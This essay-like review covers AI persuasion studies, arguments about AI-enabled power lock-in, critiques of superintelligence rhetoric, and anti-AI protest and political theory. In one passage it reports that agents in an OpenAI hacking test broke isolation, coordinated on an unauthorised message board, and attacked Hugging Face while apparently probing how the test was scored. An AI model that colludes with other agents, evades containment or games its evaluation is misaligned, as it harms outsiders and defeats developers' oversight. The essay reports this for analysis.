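There is now much better evidence that AI can change people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) describe four experiments they ran for the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They first published the results in June 2026 and later added a follow-up. In all, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without being told whether they were talking to a human or a machine.

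In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, except for the random members of the public, who could win £10. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, in percentage points.

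| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research and a say in the topics | 8.3 | 4.6 |

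Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The debaters used more facts afterwards but did not become significantly more persuasive, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. It lost that lead only when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. Normally its replies averaged 294 words and took under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

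The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were barely more likely to feel that a persuader had made things up when more of its claims were false.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence on average and professional canvassers raised them by less than 7, although the canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for the charity.

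Most of the effect on opinions faded. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the policies again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was no longer detectable either.

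Even a shift of 1.9 points could matter in a close election if it changed votes and reached enough people. But the experiments did not measure votes, and the participants were volunteers paid to take part in the conversation. A political campaign would have to persuade busy people to do this without pay, and its opponents could use AI too. No one tested whether AI could make people accept a ruler they disliked.

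A company whose AI assistant people use every week already has an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues note that such a company could gain influence even if everyone had equal access to its AI, because it could decide which positions the AI would argue for. Repeated conversations might also keep the AI's persuasive effect from fading. Nobody has yet tested whether a company could do this for years without anyone noticing, which is the question that matters most for political power.

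### Would people resist in time?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence permanently. The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such theories include only the feedback that makes matters worse. In these theories, he says, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, which has rarely happened in the history of technology. He expects people to respond to what they believe AI will do, much as depositors can ruin a healthy bank because they believe it is about to fail. He calls the resulting upheaval a "social singularity", which could come before superintelligence or without it.

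Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that resistance would be difficult, but not that it would fail. They expect AI companies to spend their growing wealth on influencing governments and public opinion, and they expect governments to fear falling behind other countries if they hold AI back. Jedlička shows that conflict is likely, but he doesn't show that the public would win.

The Industrial Revolution supports both sides. By Carvalho's account, it destroyed traditional ways of life and caused so much unrest that governments built welfare states to prevent revolution. But workers then could stop the factories, whereas strikes and revolts would lose much of their force against a ruler with an automated economy and army, as the previous section explained. People who want to keep their influence would therefore do best to act while the economy still depends on their work, though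 they may not feel any urgency. In a 2023 Pew survey that Carvalho cites, 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major effect on workers within twenty years, but only 28% expected it to affect their own job.

Surveillance could also weaken resistance. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China buy facial-recognition systems after unrest and that these systems help suppress it. This is evidence that AI can help a strong state deal with protests, but not that it could keep an unpopular government in power forever.

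### The argument for permanence

Dictatorships have always been vulnerable to the death of the dictator. His successor may not share his aims, and over time officials reinterpret or ignore his instructions. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could remove this weakness. A regime could store a detailed record of its values digitally and have AI systems enforce them. Many copies of these systems could check one another for errors and correct any that had drifted from those values. They argued that such an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military power backed it.

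This is a claim about what would be technically possible. It assumes that people know how to build AI that reliably pursues the goals they give it, and that no outside rival is strong enough to interfere. The founders would also have to agree on what to preserve. Some might hesitate, because a system that nobody could change would also preserve their mistakes.

But a regime could do terrible harm in a few generations, and lasting that long would take much less capable technology than lasting for millions of years. Drago and Laine add that concessions might not last. A ruler who provides welfare because he fears a revolt can withdraw it once his drones have made revolt impossible.

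The further a concentration of power had gone, the harder it would be to reverse. As long as companies need employees and governments need human soldiers, voters can tax an AI company or break it up. Once machines can replace those employees and soldiers, voters might have to rely on the goodwill of whoever controls the machines.

### Would a good ruler be acceptable?

One could accept all this if the ruler were good. The earlier safety case for a few careful holders would apply even more strongly to a single one, because he would have nobody to race. He could also be generous, since if AI made the economy many times larger, giving everybody a comfortable life would cost him a small part of his wealth. Oman shows that an autocrat with plenty of money and little need for taxes can greatly improve his people's lives.

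Equatorial Guinea shows what can happen when a different ruler has the same income. Generosity is not guaranteed even when it costs little. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that rich countries let people in poor ones starve today, although they could easily afford to prevent it.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends trying to ensure that the people with the most power over superintelligence are responsible, competent and accountable. It also recommends spreading data centres and the chip industry across democratic countries. These recommendations support putting careful people in charge of AI companies, but not giving one of them unlimited power, because a ruler whom nobody can remove is not accountable to anyone.

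He might also change, because he would be surrounded by people who depended on him and machines that obeyed him, and might seldom hear that he was wrong. The people who compete hardest for this much power may also be among the least suited to it. A defender could answer that the ruler should train his AI in advance to refuse cruel orders, even from him. This would protect people from his later corruption, but if he could never change the rules, it would also make his present mistakes permanent.

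Those mistakes could be serious even if he meant well. Many people who thought of themselves as decent once accepted slavery, and much of the pressure to abolish it came from people with little power. Drago and Laine say that social change in general often comes from outsiders who achieve unusual success, because those in power are comfortable with things as they are. If AI could outdo every human entrepreneur, scientist and writer, outsiders would have far fewer ways to rise. Hadshar thinks that even a generous welfare state run by a few people would be much worse than a future in which everyone had a say, because a small group with similar backgrounds would make all the decisions.

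A defender can reply that moral diversity includes much cruelty, and that democracy doesn't guarantee moral progress. If the only alternative were extinction, most people would probably choose a decent ruler with fixed ideas. But they would face that choice only if nobody could prevent extinction without ruling alone. A ruler who wanted power only until the danger had passed could leave the army or the supply of chips under someone else's control, so that others could force him to step down afterwards. If he insisted on controlling everything himself, they would have good reason to doubt that he meant to give up power.

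## Is the prediction of superintelligence itself a bid for power?

People might accept a ruler they could never remove if they feared something worse. In many arguments for concentrated control, that fear is of superintelligence in the wrong hands or under nobody's control, so much depends on whether people believe superintelligence is coming. Some critics think this belief is itself a source of power and that AI companies encourage it for that reason. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay from December 2025, James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, calls the prediction "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". Some of the essay's claims have much better support than others.

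### Four claims in one essay

O'Sullivan argues that the prediction of superintelligence makes the people who issue it indispensable. Executives such as Sam Altman warn that AI could end humanity while racing to build it, which lets them pose as reluctant guardians and ask for huge investments, light regulation and the final say.

He also argues that the prediction makes superintelligence seem inevitable, and that people who accept that AGI is coming stop asking whether anyone should build it. Like Bostrom, he notes that the expected date of human-level AI keeps slipping. He thinks a date a couple of decades away is convenient because it is near enough to justify spending now but too distant for anyone to be held accountable yet.

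Meanwhile, he says, they give less attention to the harm AI already does. In Amazon's warehouses, handheld devices plan workers' routes and monitor their bathroom breaks. Content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, view child abuse and sexual violence so that AI systems can learn to filter it. Finally, he argues that the prediction is self-fulfilling. Investors fund AGI because it seems near, researchers move to the funded work, and other kinds of AI research get too little funding.

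| Claim about the prediction | Evidence the claim would need |
|---|---|
| It makes its authors indispensable | Officials defer to executives because of their warnings |
| It makes superintelligence seem inevitable | Governments drop options they would otherwise have considered |
| It distracts from present harms | People or regulators who hear more about superintelligence do less about those harms |
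| It attracts the money that makes it come true | Investors pay for the prediction more than for current sales, and their money produces superintelligence |

O'Sullivan relies on history and examples, and he measures none of this. His history also shows that the companies did not invent the prediction. He traces it from the 1950s through I. J. Good, who had no AI company to promote in 1965, to the online writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and then to Bostrom's book. O'Sullivan accepts that these thinkers clarified real questions about control, but he objects to what happened to their ideas in business and politics.

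### What the executives write

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) has the best evidence about the companies' rhetoric. Pérez-Urbina uses "techno-supremacy doctrine" to mean an excessive trust in technology's power to solve social problems. He listed 19 people with great influence over AI, including the heads of the leading developers and several venture capitalists. He then chose 14 texts from 2017 to 2025, two by each of the seven people who had written most on the subject.

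He marked sentences that expressed the doctrine, such as promises of a utopian future, and sentences that contradicted it. He also marked how the writers responded to concerns about AI. He counted the marks per 1,000 words, gave each type a weight of 1 or 2, and calculated two scores:

adherence = pro − anti

balance = the smaller of pro and anti / (pro + anti)

In his example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences that treat technology as the engine of progress, with weight 2, and four that overvalue efficiency, with weight 1. Per 1,000 words, that gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points. Responses to concerns that reinforce the doctrine add 2, for a pro score of 10. If the anti score is 5, the text has an adherence of 5 and a balance of one third, which means it favours the doctrine but includes some opposing points.

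Ten of the 14 texts combined utopian promises with the idea that technology drives progress. In 13, the writer admitted risks but then justified them or offered a solution that favoured technology. In the other, a manifesto, Marc Andreessen admitted none. Five of the seven writers became more favourable to the doctrine over time. The writers were far from unanimous, however, and Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy scored strongly against the doctrine.

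These results support O'Sullivan's description of how executives write, but they do not show that anyone believed the executives. Pérez-Urbina says he did not measure effects on the public or policy. His scoring is also somewhat harsh. Admitting a risk earns one point against the doctrine, while proposing a technical remedy earns two points for it, so an executive who describes a real danger and a real safeguard scores as more devoted to technology than one who mentions neither. Finally, the study is about faith in technology in general, which is much broader than the prediction of superintelligence.

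One of his findings fits poorly with the claim about guardians. In early 2023, Musk was the only one of the 19 executives to sign an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Many of the other 18 then began to dismiss or play down concerns about AI. If fear of catastrophe had made them indispensable, they would have had good reason to keep encouraging it. Instead they talked more about prosperity and American leadership, which fits the claim about inevitability much better. Only some of the executives, such as Altman and Amodei, fit O'Sullivan's portrait of the guardian.

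### Profit or belief

O'Sullivan thinks the companies' talk of safety is theatre and their real motive is profit. The philosopher Émile Torres thinks some of their leaders are true believers. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Many followers of these ideologies hope that technology will free people from the limits of biology and eventually let digital minds spread through the universe.

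In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres calls Altman and Amodei products of this movement. Amodei has written that AI might someday help humanity overcome its physical limitations by uploading minds to computers. Altman signed up with a company that plans to preserve and digitise his brain. Torres fears that even an obedient superintelligence would be a catastrophe if such people controlled it, because the elite would turn themselves into digital beings and leave everyone else behind.

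It matters which of these explanations is right, because someone who sells a story he doesn't believe will probably drop it when it stops making money, whereas a believer may carry on at a loss and ask others to make sacrifices too. Private messages are better evidence of belief than speeches, and the early emails between OpenAI's founders suggest that they meant what they said, because OpenAI had almost nothing to sell at the time. They wanted control of the technology because they believed it would be so powerful.

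The TESCREAL label does not explain why some people build AI and others try to stop them. Yudkowsky comes from the tradition it describes, but his 2025 book with Nate Soares is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Pérez-Urbina notes that longtermism, which gives great weight to people in the far future, can lead someone either to criticise AI development or to demand AGI. Torres also takes the risk of extinction seriously and wants the AI companies shut down, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that talk of extinction mainly serves them.

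### Paying for a prediction

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, has made the fullest argument about money. *The AGI Mythology*, a chapter of its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". For example, Eric Schmidt has dismissed the climate harms of data centres, arguing that people will not coordinate to stop climate change, so AGI has the best chance of solving it. Nobody has to explain how AGI would do this, because by definition it could do almost anything.

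AI companies have treated AGI partly as a financial matter. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* describes a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. The clearest case of investors paying for a prediction is probably Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, which was worth $30 billion by March 2025 without having released a product. Its investors were also paying for Sutskever's reputation.

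Most of the money is harder to interpret. In 2025 the AI Now Institute wrote that AI had no profitable uses and none were on the horizon. That claim has held up poorly. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 covered nearly all of its operating costs, so its investors are now paying for actual sales as well as a story about the future.

Money can ensure that people try to fulfil a prediction and that other projects go unfunded, but it cannot always make the prediction come true. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on its Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared Japanese dominance in AI. AI Now itself calls the initiative a failure, even by the programme's own standards.

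This claim could also conflict with O'Sullivan's others. If enough money could produce superintelligence, then superintelligence is possible, and warnings about it are not about a fiction. His argument is more consistent if it is about how money is spent. Governments and investors could pay for other things, and the public may have to bear much of the cost if the promised breakthroughs never come. That complaint does not depend on how good AI becomes. AI Now likewise says its case against the industry holds whether or not the technology works.

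### Has the prediction become common sense?

The prediction would be a hegemonic belief in Gramsci's sense only if most people took it for granted. The design researcher Bahrami (2025) thinks AI is changing how such beliefs form. He coined the word "AIgemony" for influence that people and AI systems produce together and that helps certain individuals spread persuasive stories. Gramsci was writing about a common sense that a whole society shared, but AI can adapt a story to each listener, so people may find it harder to notice that they are being led.

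Bahrami considers AIgemony too unstable to keep an elite safely in power, and he does not assume that it benefits those at the top. Journalists and activists can use the same tools to check official stories and spread their own. AI systems may also influence people in ways nobody planned. Members of the elite who get their information from AI may keep believing their own story after everyone else has begun to question it.

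He proposes a concept but offers little evidence that it describes the world. In his one small demonstration, ChatGPT gave noticeably different answers when asked the same question about each side of a conflict. He writes mainly about narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks. His theory is about how AI could spread a dominant belief, and the prediction of superintelligence may or may not be such a belief.

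American opinion polls suggest that the companies are not very popular. Torres cites a Glassdoor survey in which the share of US employees with a favourable view of AI fell from 81% in 2019 to 43%. In a 2026 Pew survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only 10% were more excited than concerned.

But people can dislike something and still think it unstoppable. Even Bahrami writes that AI is "here to stay" and that halting its development is neither desirable nor practical. He means AI in general and may well be right. Still, his paper spends tellingly little time defending this belief, given that its subject is how beliefs become common sense. O'Sullivan's claim about inevitability is therefore plausible, although nobody has measured how much the belief has changed what governments do.

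### Does it distract from present harms?

Even before ChatGPT, experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) feared that vivid stories about superintelligence would draw attention away from more pressing issues. By 2023 the editors of *Nature* were urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday, according to *Big bang, low bar* (2024), which argues against them.

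*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online survey experiments, with 10,800 people in total, that tested this idea. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read headlines about its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or about its benefits. If reading about catastrophe distracts people, the first group should have become less worried about the immediate harms.

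The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were much more concerned about these immediate risks than about catastrophe. Looking at the issue from the campaigner's side, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) similarly found that warnings of extinction had not produced sustained public engagement, while concern rose when messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health.

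*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in concluding from the experiments that the distraction claim is simply untrue. Reading a few headlines is very different from years of news coverage. A survey participant can also worry about two things without giving anything up, but regulators have limited staff, money and time in parliament. An official who spends the year on tests for biological weapons cannot also spend it inspecting warehouses. Hoes herself was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

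O'Sullivan's evidence is mostly about governments. He notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI put its strictest duties on large future models, that Britain set up a taskforce on extreme risks, and that the European Union's AI Act has a section on the risks of the most capable models. But he concedes that the American order also covered civil rights and labour, and that the European law tries to regulate present harms. His examples fit poorly with his claim that the prediction leads to light regulation, since the American and European rules put new duties on the companies.

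In early 2025, before his essay appeared, the Trump administration replaced the American order with one about removing barriers to American leadership. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that he was there to discuss opportunity, not safety. This change should have helped workers if talk of catastrophe had been the main obstacle to protecting them, but the administration was trying to remove rules rather than replace one kind with another. This is also only one government, and it had many other reasons for its actions. A proper test would compare how many staff and inspections regulators devoted to present harms before and after they took up the risks of future systems.

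### Is the danger only hypothetical?

O'Sullivan contrasts the actual suffering of workers with a superintelligence that "remains theoretical". It still is, but AI has improved a great deal since he wrote. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at about three and a half hours for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. By May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its test tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

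Progress was even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. The best model scored under 1% in March 2026. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. With extra software that OpenAI designed to manage the model's working memory, it scored 99.9%.

These results weaken AI Now's 2025 claim that talk of AGI hides how shallow AI models are. AI Now also cited a survey in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, but they answered before these models existed. AI Now's criticism of the tests has held up better. It objected that they mostly pose clear questions with definite answers, so high scores are weak evidence that AI could cure cancer. The gap between Astra's two scores shows how much they depend on the way the test is run.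 The ARC Prize Foundation itself does not claim that Astra is AGI. When Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave AI agents two unpublished research questions, the agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

In July 2026, AI agents caused a kind of harm that critics had often called hypothetical. During an OpenAI test of their hacking ability, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four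 days later that its agents were probably responsible.

Neither the test results nor the attack proves that superintelligence is coming. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) describes the usual argument for catastrophe as a chain in which an intelligence explosion produces a superintelligence whose aims are lethally different from ours. The Hugging Face attack is evidence that AI systems can act together against their developer's wishes and harm outsiders. But skill at hacking doesn't show that a system can outperform people at nearly everything, nor does an attempt to understand a test show that it is trying to take over the world.

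The test results show that AI is becoming more capable, but a trend in tasks that take hours may not continue to tasks that take years. The results also don't show that an intelligence explosion has begun. As an earlier section explained, the best available estimate is that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration.

The attack makes it harder to separate present harms from future ones. Researchers who worry about superintelligence had long warned that AI systems might escape their developers' control, and one developer's systems have now done so and attacked another company. Critics of the industry can cite the same event, because a company that claims to protect the public from dangerous AI did not know about its own agents' attack until after the victim had announced it.

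### An interested party can be right

The people who warn about superintelligence do not all have the same interests. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) describes the debate as a battle between factions, some worried about the far future, some about today's chatbots, and some interested in revenue. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google to warn about long-term risks. Yudkowsky wants AI companies stopped, so he is unlikely to be trying to promote them.

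A claim can also serve someone's interests and still be true. If you think there is a 20% chance that superintelligence is coming soon, and an executive would predict it whether or not it was true, his prediction should leave you at 20%. If someone with nothing to gain is three times as likely to issue the warning when it is true as when it is false, their warning should raise your odds from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%. So the right response to a self-interested prediction like the executive's is to give it no weight either way and look for other evidence.

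But nearly everyone has something to gain. Researchers receive grants to study extinction, and O'Sullivan describes how wealthy supporters of effective altruism have funded the field. Bahrami cites the principle that institutions try to preserve the problems they exist to solve. This also applies to critics of the AI industry, who would have less to write about if the companies behaved well.

AI Now has a better reply, which holds whether or not the warnings are sincere. It argues that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry, because their warnings make AI sound immensely powerful and encourage a race with China. OpenAI is a good example, since it was founded partly out of fear of Google.

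Motives matter more when the question is who should govern AI. A builder who finds dry rot in your house may be right, but if he also sells repairs, you would be wise to let someone else decide how much needs replacing. AI executives are in a similar position, because they tell the public how dangerous AI is while also wanting to build it and decide when it is safe. The more accurate their prediction is, the more this conflict of interest matters, because mistakes would be worse and harder to undo.

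The executives can reply that nobody understands these systems better than their builders, and that excluding them would leave the decisions to people who know less. That is a good reason to consult them as experts, but it doesn't follow that they should also make the decisions. O'Sullivan would give the public much more say, although a public body would also have its own interests and need checks.

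Altman once seemed to agree. He told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that OpenAI was planning a way for large parts of the world to elect representatives to a new governing board. He said that if he weren't involved himself, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. Torres points out that OpenAI never held such an election, and says its board consists of Altman, several current and former business executives, a retired general and a computer scientist.

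## What is dissensus, and how do opponents build a counter-narrative?

The election Altman described in 2016 would have given outsiders a say in AI because a company chose to offer them one. The French philosopher Jacques Rancière thinks politics starts when people act as if their say already counts, even though nobody has asked them. He calls this dissensus. His work is relevant to the AI companies because their leaders claim authority mainly based on expertise, and Rancière spent much of his career attacking such claims.

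### The equality of intelligence

In *Disagreement* (1995), Rancière retells a story about early Rome. The common people, or plebeians, had left the city for a nearby hill, and the patricians who ruled Rome argued about whether to negotiate with them. Hardliners opposed it because they thought plebeians only made noise, as animals do, and could not speak. The patrician Menenius Agrippa went to the hill anyway and told the plebeians a fable about limbs that rebelled against the stomach and starved along with it, hoping to persuade them to return to their proper place. But by telling the fable, he admitted that they could understand an argument for their own inferiority, and therefore that they could answer it.

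Rancière thinks every ruler is in Menenius's position. To obey an order, a person must understand both the order and that he ought to obey it. So a ruler relies on the same intelligence that he says his subjects lack. Rancière treats equality as an assumption that people can act on to see what follows. He does not claim that everyone knows the same amount or would do equally well in an exam.

Rancière calls the usual arrangement "the police". He means the whole order that gives people their places and tasks and settles whose voices count as speech, not just officers in uniform. Under this order, engineers build, experts advise and ministers decide. Some people live under it but have no recognised standing to question it. Rancière calls them "the part of those who have no part", and for him politics happens when they speak anyway.

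Rancière's *Ten Theses on Politics* (2001) also argues that democracy rests on the drawing of lots, the last of seven titles to authority listed by Plato and one that requires no qualification. The other titles include those of parents over children, the strong over the weak and the knowledgeable over the ignorant. An AI executive who says that only the people who build the technology understand it well enough to govern it is appealing to knowledge, the title Plato favoured.

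Olsen (2021), in *Ranciere's Two Theses On Politics*, argues that the ten theses reduce to two: the dominant institutions of every society depend on material inequality, and all human beings are equal in intelligence. On this reading, no reform could abolish the police for good, and people would have to keep asserting their equality against each new version of it.

Dissensus goes further than ordinary disagreement. Two ministers might argue over whether a safety test should last three months or six, but both accept that ministers should decide and that the length of the test is the question. A warehouse worker who demands a vote on whether anyone should build the model disputes both points. Rancière's example is Jeanne Deroin, who stood for the French legislature in 1849, when women could neither vote nor hold office. Her campaign made it obvious that France's so-called universal suffrage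 excluded half of its adults.

### Adversaries, allies and reasoned agreement

The Belgian theorist Chantal Mouffe also distrusts consensus, but she is more interested in how opponents treat each other. She thinks conflict will never disappear from politics, and democracies should turn enemies, who want to destroy each other, into adversaries, who accept each other's right to fight for their views. She calls this agonism. An agonist would welcome a contest between a party that promised to pause AI and one that promised to speed it up. Rancière would look instead at the people neither party thought of as having a view.

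Mouffe and the Argentine theorist Ernesto Laclau built on Gramsci in *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy* (1985) to explain how a scattered opposition can become a single force. Suppose a nurse wants better pay, a tenant wants a new roof and a commuter wants more buses. Officials can deal with each request separately. If the same government ignores all of them, the three may come to see their demands as equivalent, because each sets them against the same opponent. Some word or slogan then has to stand for the whole chain of demands, and the more demands it covers, the less it conveys about any of them.

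Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher most associated with deliberative democracy, hoped for more than a truce between adversaries. In his ideal, everyone affected by a decision can take part in discussing it, and participants yield only to the better argument. Rancière objects that somebody has usually settled who counts as a participant before the discussion begins. Deliberative democrats can fairly reply that their ideal condemns such exclusion too. They also offer a way to settle questions that somebody must eventually decide, such as whether a company may train its next model, and Rancière offers very little help with that.

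### The London march

On 28 February 2026 protesters marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. PauseAI, founded in 2023 to seek a global pause in frontier AI development, organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new group more concerned with the harms of existing AI. The march peaked at about 300 people, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. Evans (2026) put the opening rally at 100 people in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*. A volunteer wrote in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) that "thousands" marched, far more than anyone else reported.

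The marchers had few concerns in common. Transformer spoke to picture-book illustrators who accused AI companies of scraping their work, one of whom had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". Many people brought up data centres' water use. A man with a master's degree in computational intelligence feared extinction, although he doubted that current models could do anything catastrophic. Others thought people used AI mostly for trivial things such as making memes. A lecturer who had won a class action against Apple spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI.

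Some of these views conflict. In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, a marcher called sayyesdono complained that warnings of doom amounted to advertising for AI and made the "worst possible popular front". People who think AI is mostly hype can march with people who think it may soon kill everybody, but the two groups will want different laws.

The organisers made different formal demands. PauseAI UK's *PauseAI x Pull the Plug* called on the head of every AI company to support a pause in principle, by promising to stop if all the others did too and independent auditors checked that companies and countries were complying. Pull the Plug's *March Against The Machines* (2026) asked the British government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. The marchers shared a looser demand. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's global organisation, told the crowd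 that people with different concerns had all reached the same conclusion: "slow down".

This is very close to what Laclau and Mouffe describe. "Slow down" could stand for the illustrators' complaint as well as the fear of extinction because it did not specify what should slow down or for how long. The day also had a deliberative part after the march, when people met in a church to discuss their fears in small groups and the organisers welcomed respectful disagreement.

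It is harder to say whether the march was dissensus. PauseAI's demand mostly fails Rancière's test because it asked chief executives to announce a position, and so treated them as the people entitled to decide. It also relied on the authority of scientists. British citizens already have the right to march along an agreed route, and sayyesdono pointed out that the offices were closed because it was a Saturday.

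Pull the Plug comes closer. Its spokesperson complained that politicians were giving AI the power to change people's lives and that "we didn't get any say in it", according to PauseAI (2026). Citizens' assemblies normally choose their members by lot, which is Plato's seventh title to rule, and an assembly with binding powers would give authority over AI to people without any technical qualification. The meeting in the church was a weak version of such an assembly, because everyone there had chosen to come and nobody had to obey its conclusions.

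The reactions to the march also resemble Rancière's examples. He sums up the police in the phrase "Move along! There's nothing to see here", and at Google DeepMind, security guards told Evans to step back although he was standing in a public area. Evans, who had come to mock, wrote that marchers booing nuclear power sounded like cavemen howling at an eclipse, which is roughly how the patricians heard the plebeians. But like Menenius, he then treated what he had heard as an argument and answered it. He wrote that experts in the 1970s had predicted the silicon chip would leave almost everyone in Britain idle by 1999, and that new technology had created more work than it destroyed.

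A movement with foolish aims could pass the test, because Rancière asks how people act and whose standing they change, not whether their aims are wise. PauseAI's demand might do more to reduce the danger from AI than a citizens' assembly would, even though it leaves the existing order of experts and executives in place.

### Four stories about AI

A slogan can bring people to a march, but a movement needs a counter-narrative to win their lasting support. A counter-narrative is a rival account of what AI is, who benefits from it and what choices people have. Opponents of the AI companies tell at least four such accounts.

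| Story | Opponent | People addressed | Choice offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as oligarchy | Technology billionaires and the politicians they fund | Working people, or "all of us" | Democratic limits on AI, or rule by the very rich |
| AI as an affront to human dignity | People who want machines to replace or surpass humanity | Believers, parents and anyone who works | AI as a tool, or people as raw material for it |
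| Refusal of inevitability | Companies building large general-purpose models | Anyone told to adapt to AI | Reject this kind of AI and keep other technology |
| Other ways to build AI | Firms that claim a special right to decide | Workers and communities whose data AI uses | AI they govern themselves, or AI that a few firms govern |

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, tells the first story to the largest audience. He spent 2025 giving speeches against oligarchy, and The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders's New, Necessary, Bold Act* describes his AI campaign as growing naturally out of them and facing many of the same billionaires. In a September 2026 speech, reported in Common Dreams' *In Riverside Church Address, Sanders Warns 'Dangerous Global Oligarchy' Threatens Humanity*, he said today's oligarchs believed their wealth had ordained them to rule the world, and told them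 it "belongs to all of us, not just you". He wanted Presidents Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

The word "oligarch" links AI to low wages, pollution and campaign money, so listeners who have never thought about AI already know whom to blame. But it doesn't cover the other danger Sanders talks about, which is that a superintelligent machine could escape human control. Such a machine would be about as dangerous whether a billionaire or a public laboratory had built it. Breaking up the companies or taxing their founders would not address this danger, but a ban would, because it applies to every owner.

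The journalist Gil Durán tells a harsher version in his newsletter *The Nerd Reich*. He argues that a group of technology billionaires wants to replace democratic government with rule by companies. He writes for citizens who have not yet noticed, and presents them with a choice between defending democracy and losing it. His title alone makes the billionaires enemies rather than adversaries in Mouffe's terms, because it likens them to Nazis, with whom few people would seek a compromise.

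Many religious and conservative critics base their objections on what they believe a human being is. *Antiqua et Nova*, a document the Vatican published in January 2025, argues that intelligence belongs to a whole person with a body, relationships and a conscience, and that people misunderstand it when they judge it by the tasks someone can perform. On this view, a machine that beat people at every cognitive task would still not be worth more than any person. It also raises concerns about a few powerful companies controlling AI, and warns people against making an idol of their own creation. On the American right, Senator Josh Hawley told a conservative conference in September 2025 that Americanism could not coexist with a "transhumanist revolution".

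Unlike an attack on oligarchs, an appeal to dignity still applies if AI is safe and everyone shares the profits. But people disagree about which uses of AI are degrading. Believers may differ, for example, over whether it is insulting or merciful to have a machine comfort a lonely widower. The appeal also fits awkwardly with Rancière's ideas, because a church that teaches people about human nature is claiming the authority to do so.

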